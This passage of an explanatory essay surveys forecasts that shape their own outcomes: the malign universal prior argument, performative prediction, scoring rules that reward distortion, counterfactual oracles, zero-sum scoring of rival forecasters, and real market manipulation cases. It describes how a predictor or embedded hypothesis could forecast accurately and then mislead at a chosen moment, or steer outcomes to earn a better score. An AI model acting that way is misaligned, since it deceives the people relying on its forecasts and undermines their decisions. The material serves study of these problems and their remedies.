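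No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate some of these oracles increasingly well, without ever determining how close the approximations are. A more serious limitation is that all the players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say this is hard to justify for separate people. They find it more reasonable for one agent predicting both itself and its environment, which is closer to a learner whose forecasts affect its own data.

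Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a theory of agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe with the agent inside it. Such an agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, these predictions converge to the true probabilities even if the future doesn't resemble the past. The theory uses reflective oracles to build a suitable set of hypotheses, which includes every computable universe.

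These agents can still act on their accurate self-predictions. For example, an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and cooperate for that reason. A grain of truth lets an agent correctly predict how its behaviour and its surroundings are connected, but how it uses those predictions depends on its aims.

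### Hypotheses with agents inside

Solomonoff induction's prior, or universal prior, gives every computable law a positive probability, so both bounds apply whenever the truth is computable. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts the AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2016 argument that this prior may nevertheless be "malign". He suggested that much of the weight might belong to programs containing intelligent beings, who would forecast accurately until an error served their purposes.

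Xu's essay begins with the universal prior, which favours short programs, however long they take to run. A very short program can simulate a universe with simple laws, and intelligent life may evolve in some of these universes. The inhabitants could work out that learners elsewhere use the universal prior and that events in their own universe affect it. They could then control the parts of their universe that a simple program might read as output, so that the output matches some learner's data. When the learner faced an important decision, they could change the output to influence that decision.

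Unlike the manipulators described earlier, these programs gain weight by forecasting accurately and then give some of it up to influence a decision.

The bounds limit such a program, but how much depends on its prior odds relative to the true hypothesis. If those odds are 1 to 1,000, the chance that they ever become even is at most 1 in 1,000. If they are 1,000 to 1 in the program's favour, they cannot fall as long as it forecasts perfectly.

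Suppose the program then gives a probability of one in a million to something the true hypothesis considers certain. The mixture gives the event a probability of only about 0.1%, so anyone relying on it would be badly misled. The program's odds fall to 1 to 1,000, so it can do this only once. It could instead halve the probability of the correct outcome about ten times before the odds became even. In both cases, the mixture's total loss stays within the bound of about 6.9 nats, but a single error could cause lasting harm if it led to an irreversible decision.

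The true hypothesis may not have the better odds, even though it doesn't need a second universe. Its program has to state the laws of physics and also pick out one particular sensor, on one planet, as the source of the data, which might take a very long description. The simulated beings can avoid some of that length by concentrating on learners that make important decisions.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes might be enough to specify a universe containing such beings. They might gain a factor of a million to a billion by concentrating on a few learners that use a suitable version of the prior, and another factor of a thousand by ignoring unimportant decisions. The argument depends heavily on these rough guesses.

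Critics have objected that a program that forecasts well and then misleads must be longer than one that only forecasts well. Xu replies that the switch to misleading doesn't have to be written into the program, because it would follow from the beings' own reasoning. Critics have also objected that beings with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu replies that the prior penalises length so steeply that the simplest universe might dominate, and that beings in the others could take turns or bargain.

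A stronger objection is that the beings cannot observe their program's output. They wouldn't know which part of their universe it came from, or whether a given event produced a 0 or a 1. Christiano answers that they could try many possible output rules at once. Most attempts would fail, but he expects the successful ones would still outnumber the rules that happen to record a particular camera. This works only if the beings are willing to devote resources to a project whose results they could never see.

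Beings inside a program also lack the computing power to calculate the universal prior they are trying to influence, because calculating it requires running every program for as long as necessary. They would have to approximate it. Any real learner would also use an approximation, and the beings inside its programs would have to use a still rougher one.

Cole Wyeth, who also worked on the grain of truth problem, was originally sceptical of Christiano's argument. He thought that if the universal prior gives significant weight to the possibility that it is in a simulation, perhaps we should too. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), he partly accepts the argument. Solomonoff induction assigns too little probability to its own viewpoint because it gives little weight to the possibility that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. A hypothesis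 in which someone has deliberately simulated that viewpoint can gain probability from this mistake.

Wyeth still doubts that the prior is malign in practice. The other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other universes. Running many simulations may not help them much, because picking out one of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which roughly cancels the advantage of having a trillion.

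He also argues that the threat should fade, because a complete hypothesis has to specify when the beings will intervene, and few moments have short descriptions. Among the first 2⁴⁰ moments, for example, at most about one in a thousand can have a description shorter than 30 bits. As time passes without an intervention, the learner should gradually conclude that none is coming. But Wyeth accepts that this could take many years, and that important moments may be among the easiest to describe.

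The review comment on Xu's essay argues that the problem extends beyond the universal prior and could affect any powerful learner that prefers simple explanations, can reason about other universes and has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. On this view, the remedy is to use hypotheses that describe the world with the learner in it. Meulemans and colleagues use such hypotheses, although they did not design their theory as a defence against malign hypotheses.

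Xu discusses two simpler remedies. One is to penalise slow programs, since simulating a universe until life evolves takes a long time. The other is to choose the version of the prior using precise historical details that would take a lot of computing power to simulate. Xu notes that neither is certain to work, because a fast program might still contain agents, and a civilisation with enough computing power might reproduce the history.

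In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant proposed restricting the learner to programs below a fixed length and running time. The usual bound on total error would still hold relative to the best of these programs. Another participant replied that a program with its own aims could stay well within the bound and choose when to make its errors. The bound supports both points, since it limits the total error but not its timing.

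The first participant also acknowledged that the guarantee assumes programs can only output forecasts, so it doesn't cover side channels such as tricking the hardware.

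## What happens when a forecast changes the outcome it forecasts?

People act on forecasts, so a forecaster can influence its own data even without rivals or a side channel. When a bank predicts that a customer has a high risk of default, it charges them more interest, which makes default more likely. When a navigation app predicts a traffic jam, it sends drivers onto other roads, and the jam may never form. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction.

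A forecast is scored, unlike an entry in a diagnostic log, so a forecaster may have to choose between describing the outcome accurately and making it easier to predict.

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it false. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that in 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some forecasts influence the outcome and are still correct. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. For a yes-or-no event, one exists whenever the event's probability varies continuously with the forecast, because a graph of the probability against the forecast must then meet the diagonal line where the two are equal.

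### Two meanings of "best"

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the influence of forecasts with a distribution map, D, which gives the data that would result from using each possible model. If θ stands for a model, D(θ) is the data it produces. They then define two kinds of best model:

- A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces itself.
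- A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model faces its own data.

For example, suppose that drivers fill their tanks when they hear that fuel may run short, so that a forecast of p makes the probability of a shortage:

q = 0.2 + 0.4p

The fixed point is p = 1/3, since 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 1/3. The loss is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if there is a shortage and p² if there isn't. On average, it has two parts:

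expected squared error = (q − p)² + q(1 − q)

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. In this example, the sum simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2p².

| Forecast | Chance of a shortage | Error in the forecast | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
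| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |

The fixed point is the stable forecast, but the optimal forecast is 0%. Announcing no risk scores better than announcing the correct risk, even though a shortage then happens one time in five.

A forecast of 0% never gets the best log score here, because the penalty would be infinite if a shortage happened. The best-scoring forecast, about 18%, still understates the risk. It leads to a shortage 27% of the time and scores −0.61 on average, compared with −0.64 at the fixed point.

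### Which answer does training find?

The usual response to changing data is to retrain. In the fuel example, when the model starts by forecasting 0%, shortages happen 20% of the time, so its next version forecasts 20%. Shortages then happen 28% of the time, and later versions forecast 28%, 31.2% and 32.5%. Each round leaves 40% of the remaining distance to 1/3. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model in this way if the loss function is suitably curved and smooth and the model's influence is weak enough. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Gradient descent, which improves a model in small steps, also converges to the stable model under similar conditions, as long as each step is calculated as if the current data were fixed.

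There can be several fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove correct. Retraining leads to 10% from any forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any forecast above it. The result depends on where training starts, as it did in the earlier pollinator example. The 10% and 90% forecasts are equally accurate, but the bank is usually ruined if the newspaper publishes the 90% forecast.

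Finding the optimal model requires a procedure that accounts for the model's effect on the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is usually much harder than finding a stable model. Developers can confirm that a model is stable by retraining on the data it produces and checking that they get the same model. To confirm that it is optimal, they would have to know how every alternative would perform on the data that alternative would produce.

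*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that stable models can be far from optimal. It also identifies conditions under which the expected loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that a search can reach the lowest point by always moving downhill. The expected error in the fuel example is convex, but it would not be if drivers reacted more strongly and the chance of a shortage were 0.2 + 0.7p. The expected error would then be lowest, at 0.10, for a forecast of 100%, which would lead to a shortage 90% of the time. But a downhill search that started below 37.5% would end at 0%, with an error of 0.20, and retraining would settle on 67%, with an error of 0.22.

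A system might learn to seek the optimal forecast even if nobody trained it on the effects of its forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways this could happen. The system might compare possible forecasts by their expected score. A selection process other than gradient descent, such as economic competition, might favour systems whose forecasts make outcomes predictable, as in the earlier example of a company that kept its best-scoring systems. A system trained only on historical data might start using its influence once it had some. Or developers might build powerful systems by a method that doesn't use gradients.

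Online learning algorithms can end up at either accurate forecasts or the optimal forecast, depending on how regret is measured. Oesterheld and colleagues use ordinary regret, and keeping it low leads to accurate forecasts. Other researchers use a measure closer to policy regret, and their algorithms approach the optimal forecast.

### Why ordinary scoring rules reward distortion

When forecasts don't influence outcomes, the expected score under a strictly proper rule varies smoothly and peaks at the honest forecast, so a small change to that forecast in either direction barely lowers the score. If the forecast does affect the outcome, the same small change can make the event noticeably easier to predict.

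In the fuel example, lowering the forecast from the fixed point by one percentage point makes it wrong by 0.6 points, which adds about 0.00004 to the expected squared error. But it also makes the event more predictable, which subtracts about 0.0013, more than thirty times as much. An honest forecast can be optimal only if small changes to it have no first-order effect on predictability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this condition almost never holds for a relationship between forecasts and outcomes drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, except at forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They also show that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem in general, even when influence is weak enough that only one fixed point exists.

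Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied two ways a forecast can influence a yes-or-no event. In the drift model, the event's probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as in the fuel example, where an underlying probability of 1/3 moves 40% of the way. Forecasters then gain by exaggerating, reporting too high a number when the underlying probability is above 50% and too low a number when it is below. In the reversion model, extreme forecasts push the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. Forecasters then gain by reporting too low a number when the underlying probability is above 50% and too high a number when it is below. In both models, reporting the underlying probability is the best choice under a strictly proper rule only when that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

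Chan considers a forecast honest if it announces the underlying probability, even if it is not a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after it is announced. In the reversion model, announcing an underlying probability of 80% would reduce the actual probability to 69%, so the "honest" forecast would be wrong. In the drift model, the honest forecast is also a fixed point, because announcing the underlying probability leaves it unchanged. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear what should count as manipulation when every possible forecast changes the outcome.

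Chan also considers audits that penalise forecasters for departing from the underlying probability. In the fuel example, a penalty of half the squared distance from 1/3 raises the best forecast from 0% to 24%, and a penalty ten times as large raises it to 32%. No finite penalty removes the distortion. Paying a fixed fee and relying on the audit alone would remove it, because the forecaster would then gain nothing from a predictable event. But the penalty depends on the probability that the forecaster was supposed to supply, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

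### How large are the errors?

Oesterheld and colleagues derive limits on how wrong an optimal forecast can be. For a yes-or-no event and the squared-error score, the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the fuel example, this limit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which equals the gap between a forecast of 0% and a shortage rate of 20%.

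With only two possible outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the gap as small as desired. The incentive to distort the forecast comes from the difference between the forecaster's score if the event happens and if it doesn't. The penalty for being wrong, which counters this incentive, depends on how quickly that difference changes with the forecast. If the difference grows exponentially as the forecast rises, the penalty can be large relative to the incentive at every forecast. In the fuel example, an exponential rule steep enough to keep the gap to one percentage point would lead the forecaster to report 35%, and a shortage would happen 34% of the time.

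But under that rule, the penalty for a given mistake would be nearly 800 times as large when the true probability was two thirds as when it was one half. A system trained this way might learn to forecast well in one range and badly in the other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the stakes vary enormously under every scoring rule that keeps errors small. Such rules can still favour one fixed point over another. In the bank example, a rule whose stakes rise with the forecast would reward the newspaper for forecasting a 90% chance of a run.

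With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule, however impractical, can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. When the forecast's influence is weak, the smallest error bound that any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to the strength of that influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random relationships between forecasts and outcomes, each with five possible outcomes, and obtained results for 948. Under the squared-error score, the optimal forecast was on average 0.100 from the resulting probabilities and 0.152 from the fixed point. These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities, and wrongly moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of 0.1. The middle half of the errors were between 0.042 and 0.138. Forecasts had a great deal of influence in these simulations, since announcing a different outcome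 as certain led to a completely different set of probabilities. The results show that distortion can be substantial, but not how large it is for real forecasts.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system whose answer affects its score only when nobody sees it. In a small, random fraction of cases, a machine hides the answer, waits for the outcome and calculates the score. In all other cases, the system gets a score of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Its score therefore never depends on how readers react. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a causal diagram in which no path leads from the state of the actual world to the reward.

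The system forecasts what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which may differ from what happens when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit if people did. The network's error fell to zero in the unread cases but not in the others. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the network learned to predict 6, but the company earned 7.8 when people saw that prediction. A forecast that allowed for its own effect would have been 10.5.

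The design also requires that the automatic scoring be safe from manipulation and that the question have an answer even when nobody reads the forecast. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors still give the treatment when the forecast is hidden. Operators also can't respond to a hidden answer by asking a second system the same question, because the first system could then be forecasting the effect of the second one's answer.

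This remedy suits questions where the forecast has little effect on the outcome, or where people want to know what would happen without the forecast. It is less useful for a public forecast of a fuel shortage, because readers want to know the risk after everyone has heard the forecast.

### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecaster can predict what would happen under each possible response to a forecast, instead of hiding the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of policymakers who impose social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%. Suppose distancing always prevents a large outbreak, and one always occurs without it. Then no single forecast can be correct, but a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases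 without distancing and few with it.

Conditioning the forecast on the response works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and nothing else connects the two once the response is known. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if one knows only which variables can affect which, this condition is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. The response must therefore be described in enough detail to cover every way the forecast affects the outcome. For example, if a forecast affects both whether the government imposes distancing rules and how strictly people follow them, conditioning on the government's decision alone isn't enough.

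Even when a correct forecast exists, a forecaster may score better by giving a false one. Suppose a decision-maker chooses between two actions, which succeed 50% and 25% of the time. An honest forecaster leads them to the better action and has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead says the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker chooses the other one, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected error falls to 0.19. The false forecast is never tested, because the decision-maker doesn't take the action it was about. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm used an example like this in 2010, when they proved that no scoring rule for a single forecaster removes the incentive to lie if it treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always picks the action that looks best.

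Boeken and colleagues describe two repairs. One rewards the forecaster for how well the decision turns out, plus a small reward for accuracy. This requires the decision-maker to specify in advance how good each outcome would be. The accuracy reward must also be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, or the forecaster might give up a good decision to earn it.

The other repair removes the reward for predictability by estimating only the first part of the squared error, the gap between forecast and reality. One outcome isn't enough to separate this gap from bad luck, but two or more outcomes under the same forecast are. If a fraction r of n cases had the event, the estimated penalty for a forecast of p is:

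(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

Suppose a forecaster announces 0% for two similar regions, and each has an independent 20% chance of a fuel shortage. The penalty is 1 if both have shortages, which happens 4% of the time, and 0 otherwise. It averages 0.04, the same as the error in the first row of the table above. At the fixed point, it averages zero. This repair also works for unconditional forecasts if a fixed point exists, but it doesn't help to choose among several fixed points. It also needs comparable cases that receive the same forecast, which a forecaster of a single election or war doesn't have.

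### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy uses two or more forecasters. Each forecaster's final score is its ordinary score minus the average of the others' ordinary scores, so the final scores add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the decision-maker to an action with a more predictable result, every forecaster benefits equally, so none gains an advantage.

With the log score, lying about the better action in the previous example raises a lone forecaster's expected score from −0.69 to −0.56. If a rival forecasts the chosen action honestly, the rival's expected score also rises to −0.56, so the liar gains nothing when forecasters are rewarded for the difference between their scores. Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, then in any equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they also knew those probabilities. The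 proof assumes an "optimistic" decision-maker, who judges each action by the most favourable forecast for it. If one forecaster understates the value of the best action, another can report honestly, get that action chosen and outscore the first. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can give this result, so such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

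The same idea works for the fuel forecast. Suppose one forecaster publishes a forecast, p, and a second sees it and submits another that stays secret until the outcome is known. The second forecaster can't influence drivers, so its best choice is the actual probability, q. The difference between their expected squared errors is then (q − p)², so by this measure the first forecaster does best at the fixed point, where p = q. The second forecaster's score measures how unpredictable the event was. Boeken and colleagues estimate this unpredictability from repeated cases.

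In Hudson's experiments, neural networks forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, and a simulated decision-maker chose among the actions. Hudson deliberately trained the networks on the effects of their forecasts. Without zero-sum scoring, the networks became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results continued to improve. Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation by networks that had already learned to manipulate. Because the problems were small and artificial, the experiments mainly confirm that the theory works when its assumptions nearly hold.

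### Does relative scoring reward surprising a rival?

Bayes' rule also scores hypotheses relative to each other, and earlier examples showed that a manipulator can gain by causing events that its rivals don't expect. Hudson's result avoids this by assuming that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, including those for each action, so no forecaster can surprise another by influencing which action is chosen.

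The incentive returns if one forecaster knows more than the other. Suppose a decision-maker wants a project to succeed and averages the reports of two forecasters, A and B. Project X has a 60% chance of success and project Y has a 10% chance. A knows this, but B knows nothing about either project and reports 50% for both.

| A's reports for X and Y | Averages for X and Y | Project chosen | A's expected lead over B |
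|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 10% | 55% and 30% | X | 0.02 nats |
| 0% and 10% | 25% and 30% | Y | 0.37 nats |

By lying about X, A gets the decision-maker to choose Y, the project B is most wrong about. Nobody tests the lie, and the chance of success falls from 60% to 10%. The optimistic rule would help here because B's report would keep X at 50%, tied with Y. A's lie would then work only if the decision-maker broke the tie in favour of Y.

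Zero-sum scoring therefore removes the reward for making the world more predictable to everyone, but it can still reward one forecaster for exploiting what another doesn't know. This danger is smaller when the forecasters have similar information. In some of Hudson's experiments, the forecasters were two slightly different versions of the same network, and their disagreements did not bring manipulation back. However, similar forecasters may also make the same mistakes and so fail to expose each other's errors.

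The theorem also covers only the influence a forecaster has through its forecasts. Zero-sum scoring would reward a forecaster that secretly bribed a candidate to withdraw from an election, or secretly wrote a persuasive log entry, and forecast the result.

### Accuracy without knowledge

Perdomo's 2025 paper on Morgenstern's question shows that a forecaster can always find valid forecasts efficiently, even when outcomes jump suddenly as the forecast changes, though the forecaster may have to randomise. For example, no single forecast is correct for the earlier coin machine, which produces tails whenever the forecast for heads is at least 50% and heads otherwise. But if the forecaster randomly announces 49.9% half the time and 50% the other half, the coin lands heads in half of all tosses, which nearly matches the average forecast of 49.95%.

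The coin always landed heads after a 49.9% forecast, which a separate check of those forecasts would reveal. Perdomo's guarantee covers a chosen collection of tests, such as whether forecasts are right on average for each of several groups of people. A test that treats nearly equal forecasts almost alike would not detect the coin's pattern.

A forecast can pass every such test and still be uninformative. Perdomo proves that forecasts can match the resulting probabilities perfectly yet explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible expected error. Suppose, for example, that an event's probability always equals the forecast. A forecast of 50% is then correct, but the event is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are also correct, and they have no error. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of these to the other, although a forecast of 0%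 prevents the event and a forecast of 100% causes it.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) studies how many times a developer has to release a new model before retraining no longer helps. The developer can pick a model at random from a fixed mixture for each prediction. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the data that the whole mixture produced. For models with d adjustable parameters, the paper's method finds a mixture within ε of stability after roughly d × log(1/ε) releases, no matter how forecasts affect the data. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore about doubles the number of releases, whereas earlier methods needed a number that grew as a power of 1/ε. If forecasts affect the data weakly enough, averaging the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. A forecast that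 is stable in this sense can still be uninformative.

### Changing the world and learning from it

Forecasters usually train a model on a limited sample and then apply it more widely. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues study what happens when people in the sample, the wider population or both react to the forecasts. In the worst case, the two groups react in opposite ways. For example, drivers in a trial of a navigation app might follow its forecasts and make them come true, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. The model would then look very accurate in the trial but fail in wider use.

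Rodemann and colleagues derive limits on how much worse a model can perform outside its sample. These limits loosen as a larger share of the sample reacts to forecasts, which creates a trade-off between changing people's outcomes and learning from them. A job centre that uses forecasts to decide who gets training may help more people by training more of them, but its records then become less useful for predicting how new job seekers would fare.

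Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with the records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded characteristic had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. Treating these changes as reactions to forecasts, they calculate with 95% confidence that a retrained model's average loss on the wider population would exceed its loss on the sample by no more than 0.30 nats. Ordinary sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this, and the reactions for the other 0.29. This limit is large, given that always forecasting 50% gives a loss of only 0.69 nats. But it allows for the worst possible reactions, and the data contained no record of actual forecasts, so the example doesn't measure how much reactions harmed a real model.

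Retraining on a sample that has reacted to the model loosens the limit further, because the sample becomes less like the original population. But retraining also provides information about how strongly people react. Rodemann and colleagues therefore suggest using the original model for the wider population and using the later rounds of retraining to estimate how many people will respond to it.

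## Do betting markets, which update like Bayes' rule, get gamed this way?

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents works as a forecast of 60%. If traders follow a well-known betting rule, money moves between them exactly as weight moves between hypotheses under Bayes' rule. A trader who can cause an unlikely event is then like a hypothesis that can influence its own data. There is strong evidence that some traders have changed the results they were betting on, but people can do this deliberately, after spotting an opportunity. Markets are therefore evidence that manipulation can be profitable, but not that Bayes' rule alone would produce it.

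### Money as hypothesis weight

The Kelly rule sets the size of each bet so that a gambler's wealth grows as fast as possible over many bets. For a yes-or-no event, it amounts to dividing all one's money between "yes" and "no" contracts in proportion to one's own probabilities. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) prove in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that when every trader does this, the price is the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth.

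Suppose trader A has $60 and thinks an event is 80% likely, while trader B has $40 and thinks it is 30% likely. The price is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%.

| | Trader A | Trader B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth before | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| Spent on "yes" at 60 cents | $48 | $12 | $60 |
| Spent on "no" at 40 cents | $12 | $28 | $40 |
| Wealth if the event happens | $80 | $20 | $100 |
| Wealth if it doesn't | $30 | $70 | $100 |

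A Bayesian learner that gave A's forecast a weight of 60% and B's a weight of 40% would end up with the same numbers: 80% and 20% if the event happened, and 30% and 70% if it didn't. In general, if the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by their probability for it and divided by the price. (A doesn't need to buy both kinds of contract. A "yes" and a "no" together always pay $1, so A could instead buy 50 "yes" contracts and keep $30 in cash.)

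Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and kept their beliefs fixed. After an event occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, the distribution of wealth across their beliefs closely matched the posterior of a Bayesian who had seen the same results. The market also has the same guarantee on its total log loss as a Bayesian mixture, with each bettor's starting share of wealth in place of a hypothesis's prior.

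Many gamblers bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount, which is equivalent to betting the full amount with a belief between their own and the market price. For example, someone who believes 80%, sees a price of 60% and bets a fifth of the Kelly amount acts like a full Kelly bettor who believes 64%. These gamblers partly defer to the price, which matters if someone has tampered with it.

### A market in unlikely events

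Suppose that everyone in a market gives an event a 1% chance, except for one trader who has 1% of the money and can cause the event nine times out of ten. If they all bet by the Kelly rule, the price is about 1.9%. The manipulator ends up with 48% of all the money if the event happens and about 0.1% if it doesn't. On average, the logarithm of the manipulator's wealth grows by 3.2 nats in a single round.

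The log-writing hypothesis described earlier gained weight slowly because readers paid little attention to it until it already had a lot of weight. A trader's power to cause an event need not depend on wealth, so even a small trader can gain wealth quickly.

Demski compares this problem to an assassination market. Any market on how long a public figure will live also gives traders a financial incentive to kill that person, because the death is hard for most traders to predict but easier for one of them to cause. A trader who causes an event gets the same payout as one who learned about it in advance.

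Demski also wrote a short story about the Predict-O-Matic, a forecasting machine built to be as accurate as possible that ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes two passages that suggest opposite effects. In one, the machine might favour a bleak but reliable future because it would be easy to predict. The other suggests that a well-functioning prediction market rewards anyone who can "shake things up", perhaps by assassinating someone, flooding the streets with jelly beans, or ruining their own company while betting against it.

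The second passage fits markets better. Traders all bet on the same events, so a result everyone can easily predict is already in the price and earns traders little. But Demski was less certain than the characters, and meant the ending partly to show that none of them had got it right.

### Moving the price

One way to manipulate a market is to move its price without affecting the event. A trader who pushes the price above the event's true probability overpays, and so loses money on average unless they can profit in some other way. A politician might accept the loss to look like the likely winner.

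Some economists have argued that other traders quickly correct such pushes. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested this in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, using 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users at the time traded a play currency they could convert into charitable donations. They randomly chose whether to push each market's price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 or leave it alone. They then compared the average prices in the two pushed groups.

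| Time after the push | Gap between the groups | Share of the effect that had faded |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The effect faded by 33% in the first week in markets with more traders and by 17% in those with fewer. In a follow-up in 110 markets that used a currency traders could exchange for dollars, prices also only partly recovered during the six days with complete data.

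These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the push. Rasooly and Rozzi also left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move, so the results may not carry over to a market worth millions. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a push there might even last longer, because it would cost more to undo and other traders might take an expensive bet as a sign of information.

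A push on the price can last because other traders have limited money and dislike risk, or because they treat the price as evidence, as fractional Kelly bettors do. Hypotheses can also use the mixture's past forecasts as evidence. But a hypothesis that gives a false forecast to influence the mixture loses weight on average, and it has no outside source of weight to replace what it loses.

False information can also move a price. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate election, an unknown organisation published an apparently fake poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of the sitting senator. The price of a contract on the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as little as 63 before closing at 70. Kid Rock later talked of taking a "hard look" at running, so the poll may have influenced the race as well as the betting.

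### The Paris thermometer

On 6 and 15 April 2026, a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport recorded sudden evening jumps in temperature. Users of Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, were betting on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* reports that the market's odds implied less than a 1% chance of the temperature passing a particular level, and that an unknown user won around $34,000 by betting on the jumps. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts one user's winnings on 15 April at $21,398.

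The French weather service, Météo-France, told DL News that it had filed a tampering complaint based on physical findings on an instrument and an analysis of the sensor's data. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the trader deleted their account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Users of online forums suggested that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but the authorities were still investigating in April.

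If someone did heat the sensor, the case closely matches Demski's argument. Other traders thought the event very unlikely, and one person could cause it cheaply by changing only the reading that decided the bets, not the weather in Paris.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as it was at the start. A trader with a position in the contract can try to win by buying or selling Bitcoin just before the period ends. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied about 16,000 of these periods in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. They measured trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, where the Bitcoin price closely follows the one used to settle the contracts.

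After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. Dai and colleagues picked out the 10% of periods in which this late trading was largest relative to the rest of the period. They did not use the contract's price or result to choose these periods. The next table compares how often the less likely side won in the other periods with how often it won in the chosen periods when the late trading favoured it.

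| Market's probability for the favourite, ten seconds before the end | Underdog wins without a large push | Underdog wins with a push in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

As in the earlier model of log entries, the most surprising results can pay best. An underdog's contract that costs 5 cents and wins 34% of the time returns $6.80 per dollar on average, before the cost of the push. One that costs 45 cents and wins 65% of the time returns about $1.44. But close contests are easier to tip, and they made up 19% of the periods with large pushes, compared with 4% of the other periods. Manipulators apparently had to weigh how much a result would pay against how hard it was to bring about.

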